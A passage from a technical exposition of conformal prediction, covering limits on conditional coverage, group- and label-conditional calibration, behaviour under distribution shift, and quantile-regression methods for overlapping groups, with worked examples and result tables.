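For the last three rows, the infimum in Theorem 2 occurs at c = 1, so no method can avoid the extra width. But for uniform noise, the infimum occurs at c = 0 and the bound is no greater than the length of an ordinary 95% interval, so the theorem implies no extra width. The simple solution is only 5% wider there, since a 95% interval already spans nearly the whole range of answers.

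More data do not reduce the extra width, because the bound is the same for every n.

### Restricting the groups

The sets of inputs in the proof are lists of scattered points, not groups of similar patients. Barber and colleagues therefore also studied a weaker requirement, in which the user fixes a class of sets in advance and the method must reach the target coverage only on sets in that class that have probability at least δ. The class might contain all balls, each holding the patients within some distance of a central point. It always contains the set of all inputs, so the requirement includes marginal coverage.

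The important property of the class is its flexibility, which the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures. A class shatters a collection of points if, for every subset of those points, some set in the class contains that subset and none of the other points. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can shatter. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2. They shatter any two points but no three, because an interval containing the outer two also contains the middle one. In d dimensions, balls and half-spaces (the regions on one side of a flat boundary) both have VC dimension d + 1.

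A class can contain many groups and still have a low VC dimension. Shattering m points takes 2ᵐ different sets, so a class of one million groups has VC dimension at most 19.

Barber and colleagues give a version of split conformal prediction that works for any class. With n calibration examples and absolute residuals as scores, it has three steps.

1. Count the calibration examples N(G) in each set G. Keep the set if N(G) is at least δn(1 − √(2 ln n/(δn))), slightly less than the expected number for a set with probability δ.
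2. For each set kept, sort the scores of its N(G) examples and let q(G) be the one in position ⌈(1 − α + 1/n)(N(G) + 1)⌉, counting from the smallest.
3. For a new input x, find the largest q(G) among the kept sets that contain x, and use it as the half-width of the interval around the model's prediction.

Theorem 3 of the paper establishes coverage of at least 1 − α on every set G in the class whose probability is at least δ. The interval can miss on G only if step 1 dropped G or the test score exceeds q(G), because the half-width is at least q(G) whenever G is kept. For independent draws, step 1 drops G with probability at most 1/n. The test score exceeds q(G) with probability at most α − 1/n by the usual rank argument, because step 2 uses a slightly stricter level. The total probability of a miss is therefore at most α.

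Taking the largest threshold can make prediction sets larger than necessary. In the example with quiet and noisy halves, let the class contain the two halves and the set of all inputs, with α = 0.1 and a large calibration set. The thresholds are 1.64 for the quiet half, 4.93 for the noisy half and 3.85 for all inputs. Noisy inputs correctly get 4.93, but quiet inputs get 3.85 instead of 1.64 because they also belong to the set of all inputs. The largest threshold can also be hard to compute, because there may be infinitely many sets to search. Barber and colleagues left an efficient search as an open question even when the sets are balls.

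### When the restriction helps

By Theorem 5, if the VC dimension is at most a constant times δn/ln² n, then for any given input, with probability at least 1 − 1/n, the interval is nearly the one that the same rule would produce if the user knew the distribution, with small shifts in the effective values of α and δ. The shift in α is of order √(VC · ln² n/(δn)). This benchmark still uses the largest threshold, so a "nearly optimal" interval can still have the waste just described.

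A corollary shows that if the noise has the same symmetric, single-peaked distribution everywhere and the model converges to the true mean, the method's interval approaches the shortest possible interval with ordinary 1 − α coverage, so the 43% penalty for Gaussian noise disappears.

At the other extreme, Theorem 4 shows that restricting the class may not help at all. It uses an "almost-everywhere" VC dimension, the largest m for which the class shatters almost every collection of m points, whereas the ordinary VC dimension requires only one such collection. For balls and half-spaces, this dimension is again d + 1. If the almost-everywhere dimension is at least 2n + 2 and the inputs have a density, the lower bound on length is the same as in Theorem 2. The threshold is 2n + 2 because the proof needs a set in the class that separates n + 1 points in B from n + 1 points outside it.

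Theorem 4 assumes that the guarantee holds for all exchangeable data, which is stronger than assuming it holds only for independent draws. Under the weaker assumption, Barber and colleagues could prove the result only when this dimension is much larger than n², because independent draws from a short list repeat entries too often.

The paper also says that the method in Theorem 3 satisfies the stronger guarantee, but this seems to be a mistake, since the 1/n bound for step 1 needs independent draws. For example, let α = δ = 0.1, and let the class contain G and the set of all inputs. Residuals are large in G and close to zero elsewhere. A single fair coin toss sets G's share of the data at either 5% or 15%, so its average share is 10%. If the share is 5% and the calibration set is large, step 1 drops G, the threshold stays close to zero and the method misses every member of G. A random member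 of G comes from this case with probability 5/(5 + 15), so the miss rate on G is at least 25%, which exceeds α. The guarantee therefore fails even though the data are exchangeable. This means the two theorems concern different guarantees, and for independent draws neither settles the question in the wide range between δn/ln² n and n².

For balls and half-spaces, the number of input features, d, determines which case applies. When n = 1000 and δ = 0.1, δn/ln² n is only about 2, so Theorem 5 offers little even in two or three dimensions. With the same δ, it is about 12 for n = 10,000 and about 520 for n = 1,000,000. The bound in Theorem 4 applies when d is at least 2n + 1, which is 2001 features for n = 1000. Numerical representations of text and images often have more features than that.

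The method of Theorem 3 can fail sooner, even with independent draws. Once d is at least n, balls and half-spaces shatter almost every collection of n + 1 points, such as the calibration inputs plus a new input x. Some ball then contains x and, among the calibration examples, only those with the largest scores. With n = 1000, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, step 1 keeps sets with as few as 63 examples, so every input gets a threshold at least as high as the one from the 63 largest scores, which is the third-largest score of all 1000. The simple solution, a 99.5% target, would use the fifth-largest score and give a shorter interval. In such high dimensions, "patients within some distance of a point" can describe almost any selection of the patients in the data, so requiring coverage only on balls barely weakens the requirement.

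### Later work on feasible guarantees

With a class of low VC dimension, some error remains in what a single calibration set can achieve. Areces, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Two fundamental limits for uncertainty quantification in predictive inference*, keep the calibration set fixed when they measure coverage, because a method that ignores the data and outputs everything or nothing at random would otherwise look perfect. They give each input a weight of +1 or −1 according to a function from a class of VC dimension d, and define the error as the largest weighted gap between coverage and 1 − α. For any way of choosing a threshold at each input, the expected error in the worst case is at least a constant times

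√(dα(1 − α)/n).

If all the inputs lie on d points that the class shatters, the signs can match the direction of the gap at each point, so the error is the average absolute gap. Each point has about n/d calibration examples, and a threshold based on m examples typically has a coverage error of order √(α(1 − α)/m). For d = 10, n = 1000 and α = 0.1, m is about 100 and the error is 3 percentage points, up to the constant, and halving it takes four times as much data.

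This bound holds even when the scores have smooth, well-behaved densities. Areces and colleagues also show that a quantile-regression method by Gibbs and others achieves the same dependence on d and n under mild conditions. Replacing the single threshold with a lower and an upper limit on the score improves the rate by at most a constant factor.

Other work finds similar rates. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves an upper bound of order √(α(1 − α)d ln n/n) that holds with high probability for a family of weights at once. The weights are combinations of d features with coefficients that total at most 1 in absolute value. This family is smaller than the one in the lower bound, so the two results do not match exactly. For group-conditional coverage, *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization*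 (2026) improves an earlier error rate of n^(−1/4) to n^(−1/2).

Errors can be smaller if the guarantee averages over calibration sets. *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) considers weights that are linear combinations of d fixed functions, scaled to have mean 1 and be at most K. Coverage on a group corresponds to such a weight only if the group has probability at least 1/K, so K plays the role of 1/δ. The paper quotes a 2025 bound of Kd/(n + 1) on the coverage error. With K = 10, d = 20 and n = 10,000, average coverage is within 2 percentage points of the target on every group in the family that makes up at least 10% of inputs.

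A different approach allows some groups to have poor coverage but limits how many. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control*, draw a reweighting w at random, for example a bell-shaped weight centred on a random input. Let m(w) be the miss rate under that weight with the calibration set fixed, so that for a narrow bell it describes the neighbourhood of one input. The guarantee is

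(E[m(w)ᵏ])^(1/k) ≤ α.

With k = 1, this limits only the average of m(w). Larger values of k penalise high miss rates more heavily, and as k grows the condition approaches m(w) ≤ α for every weight. By Markov's inequality, the probability that m(w) is at least ε is at most (α/ε)ᵏ. For α = 0.1, at most a quarter of the random weights can have a miss rate of 20% or more when k = 2, and at most an eighth when k = 3.

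The method for k = 2 splits the calibration set into pairs and draws one random weight for each pair. For two independent examples with the same weight, the weighted probability that both miss is the square of the probability for one, so double misses can be used to estimate m(w)². The method then chooses the smallest threshold at which the weighted rate of double misses, plus a small correction, is at most α². The guarantee is exact in finite samples, except that it uses an estimate of each weight's average size. For larger k, the method needs groups of k examples and far more data to keep the sets small, so Lee and Ren recommend k = 2.

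Their method uses the same threshold for every input, so it can reduce high miss rates only by enlarging all the sets. Suppose the random weight selects either the quiet or the noisy half of the earlier example, with equal probability. At α = 0.1, the condition allows a miss rate of √0.02, or about 14%, on the noisy half, because the quiet half has almost no misses. The half-width is then 4.41, between the 3.85 of ordinary split conformal prediction and the 4.93 needed for 90% coverage on noisy inputs.

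Lee and Ren contrast their guarantee with coverage on all large subsets, which they say requires infinite width even with unlimited data. This overstates Theorem 2, whose bound is finite whenever L_P is finite, as it is with Gaussian noise.

In one simulation, the noise has standard deviation 1 for inputs between 0 and 8, and 5 for inputs between 8 and 10. With absolute residuals, split conformal prediction misses too often for some inputs, probably those above 8, and the new method lowers these miss rates by widening the intervals. With a score based on estimated quantiles, which adapts to the noise at each input, the two methods give similar intervals and both keep the miss rates low.

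## Separate calibration for groups and for labels

Users usually need coverage on a few groups they can name in advance, rather than on every large subgroup. If the groups don't overlap, the user can split the calibration set by group and compute a threshold for each. This method, called Mondrian conformal prediction after Piet Mondrian's paintings of separate rectangles, guarantees coverage within each group if the examples are exchangeable.

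### The category-wise p-value

The user first fixes a rule that assigns every pair of an input and an answer to exactly one category. The rule may depend on the training data but not on the calibration data. For a new input x, each candidate answer y then gets a p-value,

p(y) = (1 + M) / (1 + m),

where m is the number of calibration examples in the same category as (x, y), and M is the number of those whose score is at least s(x, y). The prediction set contains every y with p(y) > α.

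A small p-value means few examples in the category fit as badly as the candidate. If the category has 99 examples and seven of them score at least as high as the candidate, the p-value is 8/100, so the candidate is in the set at α = 0.05 but not at α = 0.1. The condition p(y) > α holds exactly when the candidate scores no higher than the k-th smallest score in its category, with k = ⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉. The method is therefore ordinary split conformal prediction, run separately in each category.

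Angelopoulos and colleagues give the proof in a general form. It adds one step to the marginal case, which is to fix the list of which examples belong to a given category, with the test example among them. Reordering these examples among themselves doesn't change the list, so they are still exchangeable. The rank of the test score among the m + 1 scores is then uniform, apart from ties, and the usual argument gives coverage of at least 1 − α. This is true for every possible list, so it is also true on average over the lists.

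In the earlier example with quiet and noisy inputs, separate calibration gives the ideal half-widths of about 1.64 and 4.93, with 90% coverage in both halves. But the categories have to match the source of the uneven coverage. If the user split the same inputs by day of the week, every threshold would stay near the pooled value and the noisy inputs would still be covered too rarely.

### Categories based on the true label

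A category can depend on the input, such as the patient's age group, or on the true answer, such as the patient's disease. An input category is known when the query arrives, so the method needs only one threshold for that query. The true label is unknown, so the method tests each candidate label against the threshold for that label: C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q(y)}. This gives label-conditional coverage,

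P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁) | Yₙ₊₁ = y) ≥ 1 − α, for every label y that occurs with positive probability.

The impossibility results for fixed inputs don't apply here, because a label with positive probability eventually recurs in the calibration data.

Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, motivate label-conditional coverage with the example of a system that suggests diagnoses from CT scans of the head. Its sets contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time but never include rare, dangerous conditions such as a brain haemorrhage. Label-conditional coverage rules this out, because at least 90% of haemorrhage scans must produce a set that includes haemorrhage. Ding and colleagues also argue that coverage at a fixed input is hard to interpret for images, because a given picture of a dog always shows a dog, so its true label isn't random.

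Label-conditional coverage measures how often prediction sets include haemorrhage when a scan shows one, not how likely a haemorrhage is when a set includes it. Suppose one scan in 1000 shows a haemorrhage, and the sets include haemorrhage for 90% of these scans and for 10% of the others. Then fewer than one in 100 of the sets that include haemorrhage are for scans that show one.

Vovk tested label-wise calibration on Spambase, a collection of 4601 messages labelled as email or spam. He trained boosted decision trees on 2602 messages, calibrated on 999 and tested on 1000, and repeated this for eight random splits. The table gives the averages at α = 5%. An "empty" set contains neither label, and a "double" set contains both.

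| Calibration | Error on email | Error on spam | Empty sets | Double sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 3.64% | 9.06% | 0.95% | 0.41% |
| One threshold per label | 5.10% | 5.15% | 0.33% | 1.15% |

With one threshold, the error rate was higher for spam in all eight splits. Separate thresholds removed the difference and added only about 0.014 labels to the average set. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) reports the same problem and fix for models that search for promising drug molecules, where the minority class gets too little coverage.

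The tolerated error can also differ between categories. Losing a real email is worse than letting spam through, so Vovk suggests marking a message as spam only if the p-value for "email" is at most some small ε. The filter then marks a real email as spam with probability at most ε. For ε = 0.1%, it needs at least 999 real emails in the calibration set before it can mark anything as spam.

### The price in data

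Each category now needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration examples of its own to have a finite threshold. A label with fewer examples is in every prediction set. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes the consequence for medical triage with two labels. If the calibration set has too few patients who suffered the serious event, every prediction set includes that event, and the system can never clear a patient as low-risk.

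Even above the minimum, coverage in a small category depends heavily on which examples are in the calibration set. For independent draws without ties, this coverage follows the Beta distribution given earlier, with the size of the category in place of n. The last two columns of the table are for a category of 100 examples.

| Target coverage | Smallest usable category | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that the miss rate exceeds 1.5α |
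|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3.0 points | 5.5% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1 points | 12% |
| 99% | 99 | 1.0 point | 22% |

At a 90% target, nine calibration sets in ten give a category with 100 calibration examples coverage between about 85% and 94.5%. That range may be acceptable for one category, but with 1000 such categories, about 55 will have coverage below 85% after any given calibration. With only ten examples in each, about 107 will have coverage below 80%. Vovk recommends at least 100 examples in a typical category.

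Crossing attributes soon leaves too few calibration examples in each category. Two sexes, five age bands and ten hospitals make 100 categories. If these are equally common, 1000 calibration examples give each category ten on average, but about a third of the categories will have fewer than nine and therefore an infinite threshold at α = 0.1. Ten yes/no attributes make 1024 categories, which need over 100,000 examples to average 100 each. A user who wants coverage for each sex and for each age band, but not for every combination, needs a method that allows overlapping groups.

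### Pooling similar classes

Image classifiers often have hundreds of classes and few spare labelled images of each. Ding and colleagues tested a single threshold with a 90% target on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1000 classes. Coverage was 89.8% overall, but 50.8% for water jugs and 99.2% for flamingos. They propose sharing a threshold among classes whose scores have similar distributions.

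1. Split the calibration set into two parts.
2. In one part, summarise each class by a few quantiles of its scores, such as the median and the 90th percentile. Group classes with similar summaries, using the k-means clustering algorithm.
3. In the other part, compute one threshold per cluster from the scores of all its classes.
4. Give classes that were too rare to cluster the threshold computed from all classes together.

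The split keeps the clusters independent of the scores that set the thresholds, so coverage of 1 − α is guaranteed within each cluster. Coverage within a class is only approximate. If the cumulative score distributions of any two classes in a cluster differ by at most ε at every point, each class in the cluster has coverage of at least 1 − α − ε. The user does not know ε, so this guarantee is weaker in practice than the label-conditional one.

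The table shows the results on ImageNet when the score is one minus the model's probability for the class. In each cell, the first number is the average distance between a class's coverage and 90%, in percentage points, and the second is the average number of labels in a set.

| Calibration images per class | One threshold | One per class | One per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2; 1.9 | 7.7; 354.4 | 4.9; 2.5 |
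| 20 | 5.2; 1.9 | 5.4; 23.0 | 3.9; 2.7 |
| 50 | 5.3; 1.9 | 3.4; 5.1 | 3.1; 2.6 |
| 75 | 5.2; 1.9 | 2.8; 4.2 | 2.8; 2.7 |

With ten images per class, separate thresholds give sets of 354 labels. Their coverage also looks less even across classes than that of a single threshold, partly because the measure penalizes coverage above the target, and a class with an infinite threshold is 10 points above it. With 75 images per class, clustering gives coverage as even as separate thresholds do, with sets a third smaller. Ding and colleagues recommend a single threshold when most classes have fewer than about ten examples, clusters for roughly 20 to 75, and separate thresholds once the rarest class has about 100.

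Other methods reduce the drawbacks of separate calibration. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (Dewolf, 2024) also considers pooling along a known hierarchy, which could mean combining the species in a genus. *Conformal Prediction for Class-wise Coverage via Augmented Label Rank Calibration* (Shi, Ghosh and colleagues) keeps a threshold for each class but shrinks the prediction sets by also requiring a label to rank high enough among the model's predictions.

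None of this helps a class with no calibration examples. Such classes are common in collections with many rare species, because training uses up most of the images. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) estimates a threshold for these classes from the classifier's weights. A class whose weight vector lies close to those of other classes is easy to confuse with them and probably needs a looser threshold. The method learns this relationship from classes that have calibration data, applies only a fraction of the predicted correction, and then recalibrates all classes with one shared adjustment.

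On ImageNet classes without calibration data, this raised the coverage of the worst class by 5.8 percentage points (confidence interval 0.6 to 11.0) at the same average set size. It made no difference on iNaturalist-2018, a collection of wildlife photographs. The guarantee can only be marginal because no data exist to check the predicted thresholds for the missing classes.

### When the data change after calibration

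Label-wise calibration also keeps its guarantee if the classes become more or less common but the distribution of examples within each class stays the same, because each threshold depends only on examples of its own class. In the Spambase experiment, about two fifths of the messages were spam. If that share rose to four fifths, the average error would rise from 5.75% to about 8% with a single threshold but stay near 5.1% with separate thresholds.

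The guarantee fails if the examples within a class change. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) tested three families of vision-language models, CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. They calibrated on ImageNet photographs with a 90% target and tested on sketches of the same 1000 classes. Average coverage was about 86%, but 10–12% of classes had coverage below 70%, and the worst class had 0% coverage. With 50 sketches per class, chance alone would put almost no class below 70%.

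The table gives their results for CLIP on the sketches.

| Calibration | Average coverage | Worst class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, from photographs | 86% | 0% | 26.7 |
| One per class, from photographs | 87% | 0% | 45.3 |
| One per cluster, from photographs | 83% | 0% | 29.6 |
| One per class, from labelled sketches | 91% | 75% | 39.2 |

Thresholds set on photographs failed on sketches because the difficult classes were not the same in both. Across the three families, the correlation between the thresholds that classes needed for photographs and for sketches was only 0.09 to 0.20. Larger models were more accurate on sketches, but the share of classes with coverage below 70% stayed at 10–13%. Labelled sketches helped most, with coverage of 75% in the worst class. Part of the remaining gap to 90% is probably chance, since 75% is the minimum over about 1000 classes.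 But many labels are needed, and with 15 labelled sketches per class, or 15,000 in total, the worst class reached only about 53%.

Unlabelled sketches can't replace them in general. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves this by comparing two possible new populations with exactly the same inputs. Some of the inputs that look least like a given class belong to it in the first population but not in the second. A method without new labels must treat both populations alike, even with unlimited unlabelled data. To cover the class in the first, it has to include the label on those inputs, which makes its sets unnecessarily large in the second. The result assumes nothing about how the old and new populations are related, so it doesn't rule out methods that rely on a known relationship, such as a change in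 class frequencies alone.

Old class-wise thresholds sometimes transfer well to new data, but the thresholds alone are not enough to predict when they will. When Han and colleagues calibrated on clip art and tested on photographs of the same household and office objects, separate thresholds raised coverage of the worst class from 19% to 86%, though the average set grew from 1.6 to 3.3 labels. When they moved a model that recognises human actions to recordings from a different sensor, coverage of the worst class stayed at zero. In a third test, from sketches to photographs in 345 classes, coverage of the worst class rose from 46% to 62%, but average coverage over the weakest tenth of classes fell from 87% to 78% and the sets nearly tripled in size.

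Han and colleagues also show that estimating the thresholds of K classes to within ε, all at once and with fixed confidence, requires a total of order K log K/ε² new labels in the worst case. The factor log K arises because the estimates must be accurate for every class simultaneously. Their method is designed to give at least 90% coverage in every class at once, with 95% confidence over the draw of the calibration data. For 60 classes, it needs 74 examples per class before all its thresholds are finite, compared with nine for ordinary class-wise calibration. For 1000 classes, it needs 101 per class. These counts assume that the user can collect examples class by class. If labels arrive at random, collecting 74 examples of a class that makes up one input in 1000 takes about 74,000 labels.

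## Overlapping groups and families of reweightings

A hospital network may want 90% coverage for each of two sexes, five age bands and ten hospitals, but not for all 100 combinations. The worst-case threshold of Barber and colleagues allows these 17 groups to overlap, but it often makes the prediction sets wider than necessary. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) introduced a method that guarantees coverage in all 17 groups at once, using a threshold that varies with the input. The guarantee also applies to reweightings of the inputs, which include groups as a special case.

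### Conditional coverage as a collection of averages

Define the coverage error of a prediction as α if the set covers and −(1 − α) if it misses. At a 90% target, the error is 0.1 for each hit and −0.9 for each miss, so it averages to zero when one prediction in ten misses. Gibbs and colleagues start from an equivalence. Coverage is exactly 1 − α at almost every input if and only if

E[f(Xₙ₊₁) · (1{Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)} − (1 − α))] = 0 for every bounded function f.

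Here 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so the second factor is the coverage error.

If the error averages to zero at each input, it still does after being multiplied by a number that depends only on the input. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* gives a short proof of the converse. It sets f to +1 at inputs with coverage above 1 − α and to −1 at inputs with coverage below it. The product of f and the error then averages to the mean absolute gap between coverage and 1 − α, which is zero only if coverage equals 1 − α at almost every input.

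No useful method can satisfy the condition for every f, but a user can require it for a smaller class of functions. If the class contains only constants, the condition is marginal coverage. If it contains the indicator of a group, which is 1 inside the group and 0 outside, the condition requires coverage within that group. Larger classes come closer to conditional coverage.

A non-negative f also describes a shifted population, in which each input x becomes more or less common in proportion to f(x). In the earlier example with quiet and noisy halves, let f be 3 for noisy inputs and 1 for quiet ones. Noisy inputs then make up three quarters of the population, and the pooled interval covers 85% of the time instead of 90%. If a guarantee applies to a class of functions, coverage holds under every shift in the class. Earlier methods handled one shift at a time, which the user had to know in advance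 or estimate from unlabelled data.

### Split conformal prediction as a regression

The method generalises split conformal prediction by treating the threshold as the result of a regression. For a threshold θ and a score S, the pinball loss is

- (1 − α)(S − θ) if S ≥ θ;
- α(θ − S) if S < θ.

At α = 0.1, each score above the threshold adds 0.9 times its distance from the threshold to the total loss, and each score below adds 0.1 times its distance. Raising the threshold slightly therefore lowers the loss by 0.9 per unit for each score above and adds 0.1 per unit for each score below. These changes balance when nine times as many scores lie below the threshold as above it, so the 90% quantile of the scores minimizes the total loss.

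To recover split conformal prediction, take a candidate answer y for the new input and compute its score. Add this trial score to the n calibration scores, find the θ that minimises the total loss over all n + 1, and accept y if its score is at most θ. With n = 1000 and α = 0.1, the minimiser is the 901st smallest of the 1001 scores. The trial score is at or below it exactly when it is no larger than the 901st smallest calibration score, which is the usual threshold. (If several values of θ minimise the loss, the smallest one gives this equality.)

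### Adding features

Fitting a single number θ is a quantile regression with only an intercept. Gibbs and colleagues replace θ with a function of the input. The user chooses d features Φ₁, …, Φ_d, such as group indicators, and the method works as follows.

1. Consider all thresholds of the form g(x) = β₁Φ₁(x) + … + β_dΦ_d(x).
2. For a new input x and a candidate answer y, compute the trial score S = s(x, y). Find the coefficients that minimise the total pinball loss over the n calibration examples and the pair (x, S). Call the fitted function ĝ_S.
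3. Include y in the prediction set if S ≤ ĝ_S(x).

For the hospital network, the features are the 17 group indicators. A patient's threshold is the sum of one number for sex, one for age band and one for hospital.

The coverage guarantee comes from the first-order condition of the regression. Suppose the candidate is the true answer, so that the trial score is Sₙ₊₁, and write ĝ for the resulting fit. Take any function f in the class that the features span, and change ĝ to ĝ + εf for a tiny ε. For each example with a score below the fitted threshold, the loss changes at rate αf(Xᵢ). For each example above it, the rate is −(1 − α)f(Xᵢ). At the minimum these rates add up to zero. If no score lies exactly on the threshold, this means that

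Σ f(Xᵢ) · (1{Sᵢ ≤ ĝ(Xᵢ)} − (1 − α)) = 0, summed over all n + 1 examples.

The test example enters the fit in the same way as the others, so by exchangeability all n + 1 terms have the same expected value. Their sum is zero, so the test example's term has expected value zero, which is the required condition. The argument requires the thresholds and the reweightings to come from the same class of functions.

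In practice, some scores do lie exactly on the fitted threshold, just as the split conformal threshold equals one of the scores. The prediction set counts them as covered, so coverage can only be too high. If the scores have a continuous distribution at each input, at most d of them lie on the threshold. Theorem 2 of the paper therefore has two parts, both for independent draws:

- Under every non-negative f in the class with positive mean, coverage is at least 1 − α. This part is distribution-free.
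- If the scores are continuous given the input, the average in the equivalence differs from zero by at most d/(n + 1) times the expected largest value of |f| among the n + 1 inputs, for every f in the class.

Randomising which boundary cases to include removes the excess and makes the coverage exactly 1 − α, even for discrete scores.

Gibbs and colleagues proved that if the method rejects one trial score in step 2, it also rejects every higher one. The method therefore only needs to find the largest acceptable score, rather than run a separate regression for every candidate answer. It can find that score by binary search or by updating a single regression with standard linear programming tools.

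### What the guarantee means for groups

For a finite collection of groups, overlapping or not, Corollary 1 of the paper states that coverage within each group G satisfies

1 − α ≤ P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁) | Xₙ₊₁ ∈ G) ≤ 1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) · P(Xₙ₊₁ ∈ G)).

The upper bound again requires continuous scores. With 20 groups that each contain 5% of the inputs and n = 1000, the last term is 20/(1001 × 0.05), or about 0.40. At a 90% target, this puts the upper bound above 100%, so it doesn't rule out sets that are far too large. With n = 10,000, the term is about 0.04, so each group's coverage lies between 90% and 94%. The lower bound holds at any sample size.

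The upper bound is often pessimistic because it counts every score on the fitted threshold as part of the group. If the 20 groups don't overlap, each contains at most one such score, and the term falls to 0.02 at n = 1000.

Each group still needs a minimum number of calibration examples. Suppose α = 0.1 and the new input belongs to a group with eight calibration examples. When the trial score is above the threshold, raising the group's coefficient reduces the loss on the new input by 0.9 per unit and increases the loss on the eight examples by at most 0.1 per unit each, or 0.8 in total. The fitted threshold therefore always rises to the trial score, and the prediction set contains every possible answer. With nine or more examples, this argument no longer applies. The minimum is the same as for separate calibration, but the hospital network has to reach it in 17 groups instead of 100 combinations.

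In exchange, the network has no guarantee for the combinations. Suppose two yes/no attributes have four equally common combinations, and inputs are quiet when the attributes agree and noisy when they differ. Each of the four groups defined by a single attribute is then half quiet and half noisy. The pooled half-width of 3.85 already gives 90% coverage in all four groups, so with a large calibration set the method leaves it unchanged. But coverage is only 80% for the two noisy combinations. Adding a feature for "attributes differ" would fix this, but the user has to identify that feature themselves.

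### Leaving the test point out

Jung, Noarov and colleagues had already used quantile regression on group indicators in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022), where they discovered the link between the slope of the pinball loss and coverage. Their method, BatchGCP, fits the regression once, using only the calibration examples, and applies the resulting threshold function to every new input.

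They also proposed a stricter, iterative method called BatchMVP. It aims for coverage of 1 − α among the inputs in each group that receive the same threshold, so thresholds that are too high for some inputs can't make up for thresholds that are too low for others. On synthetic data with 15 overlapping groups, where the j-th group contained all multiples of j, both methods generally reached the target in every group, and BatchMVP's coverage varied less between runs.

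Without the test point, however, the fitted thresholds are on average too low. Each calibration score pulls the threshold towards itself, while the score of a new example has no such influence. With only an intercept, this is the familiar difference between using n and n + 1 in the formula for the threshold, and it matters little when n is large. With d features the shortfall is of order d/n. *A Few Observations* quotes a 2021 result by Bai and others for Gaussian features and large samples, in which coverage is approximately

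1 − α − (d/n)(½ − α).

With a 90% target and one feature for every ten calibration examples, coverage is about 86%. The loss is greater for intervals whose lower and upper limits are fitted separately. If each limit is meant to miss 5% of outcomes, each falls short of its target coverage by 4.5 points, which leaves the interval with 81% coverage.

Simulations by Gibbs and colleagues are consistent with this. They fitted lower and upper limits with one indicator per input coordinate. Coverage from plain quantile regression was noticeably below the target when d/n was 0.05 or 0.1, while coverage from their own method stayed close to the target for a wide range of d/n.

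A user can compensate by running the plain regression at a stricter level. For 90% coverage at d/n = 0.1, the formula gives α = 0.056 instead of 0.1. In the simulations of *A Few Observations*, this correction worked better than a cruder one that multiplies the target by 1 + d/n, which was somewhat too cautious. Neither correction has a proof for general data, and at d/n = 0.2 the first one already requires α = 0.

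### Guarantees for one calibration set

The plain regression has a theoretical advantage. The guarantee of Gibbs and colleagues averages over calibration sets, whereas Jung and colleagues bound the coverage from a single calibration set, with high probability. But their bound on the error within a group requires smoothness assumptions about the scores, and it shrinks only as the fourth root of (d ln n)/n.

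Duchi (2025), in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, proved a faster rate for the same regression without any assumption on the distribution. The proof compares the average of the weighted misses on the calibration data with the average over new examples. The first-order condition keeps the calibration average at or below its target. The average over new examples must be close to the calibration average because the class of possible threshold functions has low VC dimension, which limits how closely it can fit the noise in the sample.

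In *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025) removed the logarithm from the rate when the scores are continuous or the user randomises them slightly to break ties. Their bound is worse for small groups, though, because it grows as 1/P(G) instead of roughly 1/√P(G).

The table gives these bounds for the 20 groups of 5% each, at α = 0.1. It omits the unknown constants and the terms for the confidence level, so the rate of decrease is more meaningful than the values.

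| Bound on the coverage error in a group | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | 1.65 | 0.58 |
| Duchi | 0.56 | 0.029 |
| Bairaktari and colleagues | 0.93 | 0.090 |
| Gibbs and colleagues (average over calibration sets) | 0.04 | 0.0004 |

At n = 10,000, none of the first three bounds is useful for groups this small. Plain regression may well perform better than its bounds guarantee, as it does in experiments when n is much larger than d. Duchi tested it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 10,000 calibration images and ten features built from random projections of the image. The test groups were the highest and lowest fifths of the images along each projection. Coverage varied substantially between these groups with a single threshold, but stayed near 90% with both plain regression and the method of Gibbs and colleagues. Averaged over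 all images, plain regression covered slightly too rarely and the other method slightly too often. Plain regression was also about 8,000 times faster.

### Groups that depend on the answer

So far, group membership has depended only on the input. Bairaktari and colleagues also let it depend on the true answer, which allows groups such as "toxic comments that mention a religion". They named their method after Wassily Kandinsky, whose paintings, unlike Mondrian's, contain overlapping shapes. The method fits a threshold function q(x, y) by the same regression, but with features of both the input and the answer. At test time it compares each candidate y with its own threshold q(x, y), as label-wise calibration does.

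The groups can also be fractional. Suppose a user wants coverage for the residents of each US state, but the data on a new person don't include the state. The feature for a state is then the probability that a person lives there, given their other data and the answer. The guarantee for residents holds if these probabilities are correct, but in practice the user has to estimate them, and errors can make coverage uneven again.

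Bairaktari and colleagues tested this on income data from up to 31 states, with 4000 calibration examples per state. Their method had a smaller average deviation from the target coverage than a single threshold or the worst-case construction. This average stayed stable as the number of states grew, although the gap between the best- and worst-covered states widened. A second test used online comments in 16 overlapping groups, defined by eight demographic attributes and by whether the comment is toxic. Their method had the most even coverage when the calibration set averaged more than 500 examples per group. At 250 per group, using one threshold per label did better, probably because it requires estimating only two numbers.

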